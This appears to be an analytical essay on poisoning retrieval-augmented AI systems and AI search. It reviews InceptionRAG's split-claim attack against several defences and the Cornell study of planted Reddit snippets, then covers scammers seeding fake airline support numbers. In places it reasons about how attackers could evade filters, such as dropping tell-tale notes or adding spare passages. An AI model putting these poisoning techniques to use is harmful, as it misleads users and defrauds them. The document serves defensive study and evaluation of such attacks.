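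The guarantee assumes that the second model will usually detect a contradiction between an answer from a planted passage and an answer from a genuine one. InceptionRAG violates that assumption without exceeding the limit on planted passages. However, it seems to have tested a weaker version of the defence. The version it describes uses a smaller model to detect contradictions, and compares the passages themselves instead of the separate answers.

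RAGForensics was also at a disadvantage because it ran as a filter before the system answered, so it had no reported wrong answer to work from. A language model told that "Tobias Renn" is wrong can easily flag a passage that mentions Renn.

### Repeating the question

FilterRAG is easier to evade with a long passage than with a short one. For each passage, a small language model drafts an answer to the question. The filter then calculates

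$$\text{density} = \frac{\text{occurrences of words related to the question or the draft answer}}{\text{distinct words in the passage}}$$

For the question "Who designed the Marlow Street Bridge?", the passage "Tobias Renn designed the Marlow Street Bridge" scores 1, because all seven of its words appear in the question or the answer. A page with 200 distinct words, where related words occur 20 times, scores 0.1. Edemacu and colleagues built the filter to counter PoisonedRAG, whose short texts are full of related words.

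InceptionRAG's passages avoid stating the answer to the question, but they still repeat the question. On HotpotQA, FilterRAG cut the attack's success rate to 15.3 percent, InceptionRAG's lowest in the table. The paper attributes this to the complexity of adding another chain of reasoning to questions that already need one. Question length might be a simpler explanation. FilterRAG was most effective on HotpotQA, whose questions tend to be the longest of the three sets, and least effective on MS MARCO, whose questions tend to be the shortest.

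An attacker could leave out the question, but the system might then retrieve the two passages together less often. *InceptionRAG* does not report how much less.

### The price in surface plausibility

The planted passages also end with short, instruction-like notes meant to make the model trust them and combine them. Without these notes, the attack's success on Natural Questions falls from 88.0 to 42.0 percent:

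| Version of the attack, no defence | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notes | 42.0% | 66.0% | 40.0% |
| Randomly chosen notes | 50.0% | 73.0% | 41.3% |
| The same tuned notes for every question | 50.0% | 65.0% | 22.0% |
| Tuned notes, with retries on failed questions | 88.0% | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The table suggests that the retries matter much more than the tuning, although the paper credits the tuning for most of the improvement. Tuned notes without retries did no better than random ones. (The 22.0 percent for MS MARCO may be too low, since the paper's breakdown of successful attacks implies that first attempts succeeded on about 43 percent of questions.) With retries, the attacker could query the system up to 25 times about one question and keep whichever version worked. Including tuning, the attack averaged about 42 queries per targeted question, and whoever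 keeps the query log might notice them.

The other attacks in the comparison apparently had no retries. Against an undefended system, the version without notes scored 42.0 percent on Natural Questions, above PoisonedRAG's 32.3 percent but below the 55.3 percent for a passage containing a direct order. On HotpotQA, both of those attacks did better than it.

The notes look like messages from a computer system, so anyone reading them in an encyclopedia article would notice them. The attack therefore hides its false claim from some detectors partly by adding text that other detectors could easily find. A rule that removed passages containing such notes might stop the attack, but it would also need testing on technical documents, where similar text could be genuine.

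*InceptionRAG* did not test its passages against a format rule, a perplexity filter or human readers. It says the added structure looks harmless to observers but reports no ratings. It also did not try warning the model about commands in retrieved text or scanning for them. Other researchers tested those two defences against ReGENT and KEPo, which contain no commands, so InceptionRAG would have been a fairer test.

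The most important missing experiment is a test of the version without notes against the five defences. If the attention filter stopped the same proportion of these attacks as it does with notes, about 35 percent would succeed on Natural Questions, still twice PoisonedRAG's rate, and the text would read much more naturally. But the notes may affect the model's attention as well as its answer, so the figure could be higher or lower.

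Dividing a claim has another cost, which does not depend on how the passages read. If a filter catches each planted passage with probability *r*, independently, and the attack needs both, its chance of getting through is

$$(1-r)^2$$

If an attack needs both of its two planted passages, and a filter catches each one independently, a filter that catches 30 percent of planted passages would stop 51 percent of the attacks. RAGForensics judges passages one at a time, and InceptionRAG kept 54.5 percent of its success on Natural Questions against it. Under these assumptions, RAGForensics would need to catch only about 26 percent of the planted passages to have that effect. Dividing the claim among three passages would make each one look less suspicious but give the filter a third chance to stop the attack.

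### Are stronger models more vulnerable?

On Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 88.0 percent of the time with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 46.0 percent with Llama 2 7B. *InceptionRAG* reports a similar trend across models with 7 billion to about a trillion parameters, and argues that larger models are more vulnerable because they are better at combining evidence. A small model given both passages may fail to connect them.

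The explanation is plausible, but these models differ in more than size. Llama 2 dates from 2023, and newer models follow instructions better, which would make the notes more effective.

The results without notes are a better test of whether reasoning is responsible. Averaged over the three datasets, the attack without notes succeeded 43 percent of the time with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 46 percent with Grok 4 Fast and 49 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Grok 4 Fast is a reasoning model and far more capable than GPT-3.5 Turbo, yet the attack's success rate was only 3 percentage points higher. The paper does not report results without notes for the small models, where the effect of reasoning might be clearer.

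Better reasoning could also help a model notice that a conclusion conflicts with six other pages. *Disabling Self-Correction in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Stealthy Retriever Poisoning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2025) found that modern models can reject false context when properly configured. InceptionRAG's models had little opportunity to do so because they were told to answer from the context and were limited to 100 tokens per response. Current models might do better with room to compare the evidence, or they might follow the false chain of reasoning even more reliably.

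### Keeping the passages apart

The paper's own defence, HODOR, prevents the model from combining the passages by having it answer from each one separately. The system then takes a majority vote. In the archive, six passages would produce "Ada Kessel", and neither planted passage would produce "Tobias Renn". HODOR consistently reduced the attack's success across datasets and models.

HODOR also prevents the model from combining genuine passages, a weakness it shares with RobustRAG. HODOR markedly reduced accuracy on HotpotQA, and Choudhary and colleagues report that RobustRAG's separate answers to HotpotQA questions were always "I don't know".

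A system might reduce this drawback by considering each passage separately first and combining passages only when none answers the question directly. It would then use the six Kessel pages to answer who designed the bridge before the model could infer a different answer. Questions that need several passages would remain exposed to the attack, and the system would have to recognise them. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement against InceptionRAG.

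GraphRAG would be harder to protect in this way, because the false inference could enter a community summary before any question arrives.

### Looking for a joint trace

Choudhary and colleagues call the trade-off between effectiveness and stealth fundamental, but their filter scores each passage individually. InceptionRAG shows that an attack can succeed without any single passage standing out enough for that filter to flag it. This limits their claim to single passages. The two passages in InceptionRAG still changed the answer together, though, so they may be detectable when examined together.

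Removing passages one at a time might well reveal the attack. InceptionRAG's passages depend on each other, unlike two pages that make the same claim, so removing either one should change the answer from Renn back to Kessel. Dividing the claim therefore gives a defender who uses this test two influential passages to find instead of one.

The second layer of *RAGuard* already runs a test of this kind, which requires generating 11 answers for ten passages. The paper does not test it on InceptionRAG and lists PoisonedRAG among the attacks still to be tried.

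An attacker could respond by planting spare passages, so that removing one would no longer break the inference. The defender could then remove two at a time, but ten passages contain 45 pairs, which brings the total to 56 answers. Spare passages also make the attack more effective. On MS MARCO, planting five passages of one kind instead of one raised InceptionRAG's success from 84 to 97 percent.

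However, planting more passages would give RAGDefender more to detect. It estimates how many of the retrieved passages are planted, then removes that many, choosing the ones that appear most often among the most similar pairs. On MS MARCO, Kim and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.976 between planted passages and 0.309 between genuine ones. RAGDefender also works when most of the passages are planted, a case where comparing each passage's influence fails. With four planted passages for every genuine one, it cut an attack's success rate on Gemini from 89 to 2 percent.

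Those tests made the genuine passages unusually easy to tell apart from the planted ones. For each Natural Questions item, the set contained one genuine passage with the answer and four that were only loosely related. In the archive, the six pages crediting Kessel might resemble one another more than InceptionRAG's pair does, and RAGDefender could remove them instead. RAGDefender's published method for single-fact questions always divides the passages into two groups and removes as many passages as one group contains, so it would remove at least one even when none is planted. Kim and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy on clean questions by 2 percent with Gemini and had no measurable effect with the other models, but their tests had only one useful passage per question to protect.

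They also tried to defeat their own defence by making the planted passages less similar, but the attack's success still fell from 97 to 15 percent. However, those passages all supported the same false answer, so they had more in common than InceptionRAG's passages need to.

RAGDefender's results against InceptionRAG are the best evidence so far of a joint trace, but they don't show where the similarity came from. Two passages that both repeat the user's question and end with similar notes will look alike whatever they say in between. If RAGDefender detected that, an attacker could remove much of the trace by leaving out the question and the notes, though the passages would be retrieved less often and the attack would succeed less often. If the similarity came from the subject matter that lets the model connect the passages, it would be much harder to remove. Running RAGDefender and the removal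 test on pairs without the question or the notes would help show which explanation is right.

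## Planted posts in live AI search

In most of the experiments so far, the researchers put the planted text into the store themselves. On the public web, an attacker first has to get it in front of the AI system. Suppose the attacker posts a comment on a local-history forum saying that Tobias Renn designed the Marlow Street Bridge. The comment has to get past the forum's spam filter and moderators, and the thread has to rank high enough in a web search for the system to fetch it. Only then can the model repeat the claim. The attacker's overall chance of success is

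$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{post stays up}) \times P(\text{retrieved} \mid \text{up}) \times P(\text{repeated} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The comment can be a single sentence of ordinary prose, so fluency is rarely a problem. But a moderator can also check the account that posted it, and users who know the bridge can object in a reply. Stealth on the public web mostly concerns the first factor, whether the post stays up.

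### What the Cornell researchers simulated

In June 2026, several news outlets reported that a 13-word comment could change what AI search recommends. One of the articles was 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*. The articles were based on *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell. A deep-research agent runs many web searches for one question and writes a report with citations.

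The researchers considered it unethical to pollute the live web, so they posted nothing online and used software to intercept the search results of three open-source agents, Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink. Whenever an agent retrieved a targeted page, the software added a short recommendation for a made-up product or business. In one case, adding a sentence of praise for a fictional Mexican restaurant near Austin to a retrieved Reddit thread led an agent to recommend the restaurant and link to the thread.

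They used questions on 11 topics, such as dating apps, brunch and how to cancel an internet contract. For each topic, they targeted the page from Reddit or a similar site that the agent had retrieved most often. These are the results with about 13 planted words on one page:

| Agent | Retrieved the targeted page | Named the product, when it retrieved the page | Named the product, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
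| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The attack got the product named in 22 to 37 percent of reports across all runs. The 38 to 51 percent given in the paper's abstract covers only the runs in which the agent retrieved the page.

Even these rates apply only if the post is still up when somebody asks the question. If moderators had removed half of such posts by then, Co-STORM's rate would fall from 30.7 percent to about 15 percent.

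The results depended heavily on the topic. When the planted text was retrieved, Co-STORM named an unknown roadside-assistance company in 67 percent of reports and STORM in 100 percent, but they named an unknown cryptocurrency in only 30 and 0 percent, respectively. The researchers suggest that the model is more sceptical of the cryptocurrency. On two topics about supplements, the agents almost never retrieved a targeted page, because few user-written pages came up repeatedly.

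The researchers later ran another test on supplements, using 460 questions based on real Reddit posts. Co-STORM retrieved planted text for 99 of the questions and named a non-existent supplement in 46 reports, 10 percent of the total.

All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to write their reports. The researchers did not attack any commercial system. Despite its headline, the Tom's Guide article *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams* notes that the study doesn't prove that anyone has fooled a particular consumer chatbot.

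### Are 13 words really enough?

Reddit blocks these agents' simple page requests, so they normally read only a thread's snippet in the search results, which is about 25 words long. The researchers added their 13 words to that snippet. A real attacker would have to get the search engine to choose the planted comment for the snippet from a thread of typically about 1,000 words. The simulation skips this step, so the 13-word results are probably higher than an ordinary comment would achieve.

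The researchers also tested complete threads, which avoids the problem. They added about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic, and the agents named the product in 18 to 31 percent of all runs. The abstract seems to describe this as poisoning an entire subreddit (one of Reddit's forums), but the test used three threads. Putting the text last made the attack harder, since agents may cut off the end of a long page. But this version needed ten times as much text, on three pages instead of one, which would give moderators much more to find.

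To avoid notice here, an attacker mainly has to keep the planted text short, because a long advertisement in a comment thread is easier to spot than a passing remark. The researchers varied the length of the planted snippet on one topic, cancelling an Xfinity internet contract. The table shows how often the agents named the made-up service after retrieving the page.

| Planted words | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
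|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 | 15.4% | 42.9% | 25.0% |
| About 13 | 72.2% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| About 21 | 100% | 88.9% | 50.0% |
| About 131 | 100% | 76.2% | 50.0% |

Each figure appears to come from a small number of runs (15.4 percent matches two out of 13), so the smaller differences mean little. But eight words was fairly clearly too short, since the agents still cited the page in most cases but often did not name the service. Beyond about 21 words, the extra text made the attack easier to notice without making it more effective.

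### Filters on the text and the report

The planted snippets tended to have lower perplexity than genuine ones, so a reversed filter, which flags low perplexity instead of high, would have an AUC of 0.675. It probably still wouldn't be useful at a fixed false-positive rate.

The perplexity scores, which seem to be logarithms, averaged 3.51 for genuine snippets and 3.29 for planted ones, with standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.28. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, a filter that flags the most fluent 5 percent of genuine snippets has its cut-off at

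$$3.51 - 1.645 \times 0.45 \approx 2.77$$

This cutoff is almost two standard deviations below the average for planted snippets, so the filter would catch only about 3 percent of them, which is worse than flagging snippets at random. The planted snippets' scores varied less than those of genuine snippets, so the most fluent snippets were mostly genuine.

The researchers then looked for signs of the attack in the finished reports. On a scale where 1 means identical, poisoned and clean reports on the same question had an average similarity of 0.86 to 0.89. Pairs of clean reports on the same topic scored 0.72 to 0.80. The researchers conclude that filtering reports by similarity is ineffective. That may be true, but the clean pairs answered different questions, so they would differ more anyway. Comparing two clean reports on the same question would have been a fairer test.

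### What moderators can see

Zhang told 404 Media that planted comments are hard to distinguish from real ones by their content. People recommend restaurants to strangers, and a moderator can't ban every recommendation just because a language model might repeat it.

Moderators can use evidence other than a post's wording, though, such as the order of events in a thread. One moderator of a Reddit forum about biohacking described a thread that began with an unremarkable request for advice about cholesterol and included screenshots from an app. After the post had attracted comments, the poster added a link to the app. The moderator believed that the app's makers had written the post and used bots for some of the comments, and deleted the thread.

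The same forum banned all discussion of peptides because it could not keep up with the promotional posts. A ban like this has perfect recall as a detector of promotional posts on the subject, but it also removes every honest post about it.

The Cornell researchers say they did not measure how long planted posts would survive moderation. None of the news reports or company accounts of live attacks discussed here includes a survival time or a removal rate either. Individual cases can't show how long planted text usually lasts, because hoaxes deleted within an hour rarely become news. One case that did become news involved an editor whose hoaxes about Russian history stayed on Chinese Wikipedia for more than a decade.

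Platforms could measure survival without planting posts by using their logs, which should show how long each post they eventually identified as manipulation was visible. These figures would omit posts that nobody identified, so they would tend to overstate how well the platforms' checks work.

### Fake support numbers

Unlike the researchers, scammers are willing to post on the live web. In September 2026, Vigilance Security, a company that sells security services, reported that scammers were planting false customer-service numbers online so that AI systems would give them to people trying to reach an airline or a bank. The company called the campaign "Dark Sourcery".

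According to Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026), the researchers built a system that found active attacks on 374 brands, including Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb and Chase. Thousands of new posts appeared every day on social media and on government and university websites. People who called the numbers reached a professional-sounding call centre that charged far more than the official rates.

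The researchers could observe the posts and the numbers directly, but some of their other claims are inferences. They attribute the posts to hacker groups running automated campaigns, and they say that removing individual posts is futile because AI systems can still read cached copies. Cached copies could keep a false number in circulation, but Globes doesn't report how often an answer relied on one or what share of answers contained a fake number. A company that sells protection has an interest in making the threat look large, though that doesn't make the observations wrong.

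In December 2025, another security company, Aurascape, had already described false airline support numbers on compromised government and university sites. Gizmodo reported that such numbers were appearing in answers from systems like Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews. The two companies' reports suggest that the method kept working for months, but the scammers may have replaced their posts many times in between.

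Unlike attacks on laboratory stores, these attacks don't require text tuned to a retriever's vectors. A false phone number can sit in an ordinary sentence about contacting an airline. The attacker instead relies on many posts and on websites that search engines already rank well. Trust scores for sources might even help the attacker, since a government or university site would probably receive a high one.

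The posts do not seem especially stealthy, either. Some of the phone numbers contained emojis and unusual characters, which Globes says helped them get past filters. A person would notice these at once, and a filter could easily look for them. Vigilance's researchers also found large numbers of the posts by searching for them, although Globes reports no false-positive rate for the search.

A phone number is also unusually easy to check. Before repeating a number for Lufthansa, an AI system could compare it with the one on the airline's website, and this check would work no matter how natural the planted text looked. There is no equivalent official record for the best Mexican restaurant near Austin.

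When a planted post succeeds in live search, it shows that no effective defense stopped it. Success does not measure stealth, because a clumsy post can get through if nobody is checking, and a well-disguised one can fail because its page never ranks.

### How often chatbots warned shoppers

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test of live chatbots by the company Podqi, which provides the closest available figure to a detection rate. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy about 151 brands. Perplexity showed a risky site, such as one impersonating a real shop, in 15 percent of its answers, ChatGPT in 8 percent and Gemini in 4 percent. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57 percent recommended it, 34 percent mentioned it without comment and 9 percent warned the shopper against it.

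The 9 percent may understate the chatbots' recall because it leaves out any risky sites they rejected before writing the answer. If a chatbot found 100 risky sites, silently dropped 80 and warned about 9 percent of the other 20, it would have caught about 82 of the 100. We can't tell from Podqi's results whether the true figure is closer to 9 or 82 percent. The results also include scam sites not designed for AI search, and Landymore gives no figure for false warnings about genuine shops.

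Landymore also mentions a BBC journalist who got the live version of ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot-dog eater. But presumably few, if any, genuine pages about his hot-dog eating contradicted the claim, so it was a much easier target than a question with six good sources.

### What the companies have said

Vigilance's researchers reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. By their account in Globes, Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was not covered by its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays people for reporting security flaws. That reply doesn't show whether Google's search or spam teams acted on the posts.

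OpenAI reportedly closed the report because the findings were "not reproducible", since a model's answers vary from one query to the next. That is a poor reason to dismiss an attack of this kind. Agents write different searches each time, and search rankings change, so a real attack will often fail to appear when somebody repeats the question. If a fake number appears in 20 percent of answers, the chance of missing it in five tries is

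$$(1-0.2)^5 \approx 0.33$$

Twenty tries would reduce this to about 1 percent. A useful test would ask the question many times and report a rate.

Reddit told 404 Media that it has spent 20 years detecting manipulated content and inauthentic accounts, and that it will ask suspicious automated accounts to verify that a human runs them. This could make automated campaigns more expensive, but it would do less to stop people who are paid to post. Reddit's statement includes no removal rates.

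AI providers can also limit which sites their systems read. For example, Google already keeps Reddit's adult communities out of AI Overviews but still indexes them in ordinary search, according to Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026) in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*. That policy isn't a response to poisoning, but it shows that Google can apply a stricter rule to AI answers than to search results.

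OpenAI may be doing something similar on a larger scale. When the Cornell researchers put their 176 questions to two commercial agents, user-written pages made up 12.1 percent of the citations from Gemini Deep Research but only 0.4 percent (three of 748) of those from OpenAI's agent. Tom's Guide takes this as a sign of aggressive filtering. The researchers are more cautious, because the agent might read such pages without citing them, and a planted comment could then still affect the answer.

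When the researchers blocked eight of these sites from Co-STORM's searches, the average quality rating of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. A language model produced the ratings, and the researchers doubt that they fully reflect the loss of first-hand advice. Blocking the sites would stop a planted Reddit comment, but not a false phone number on a university's website.
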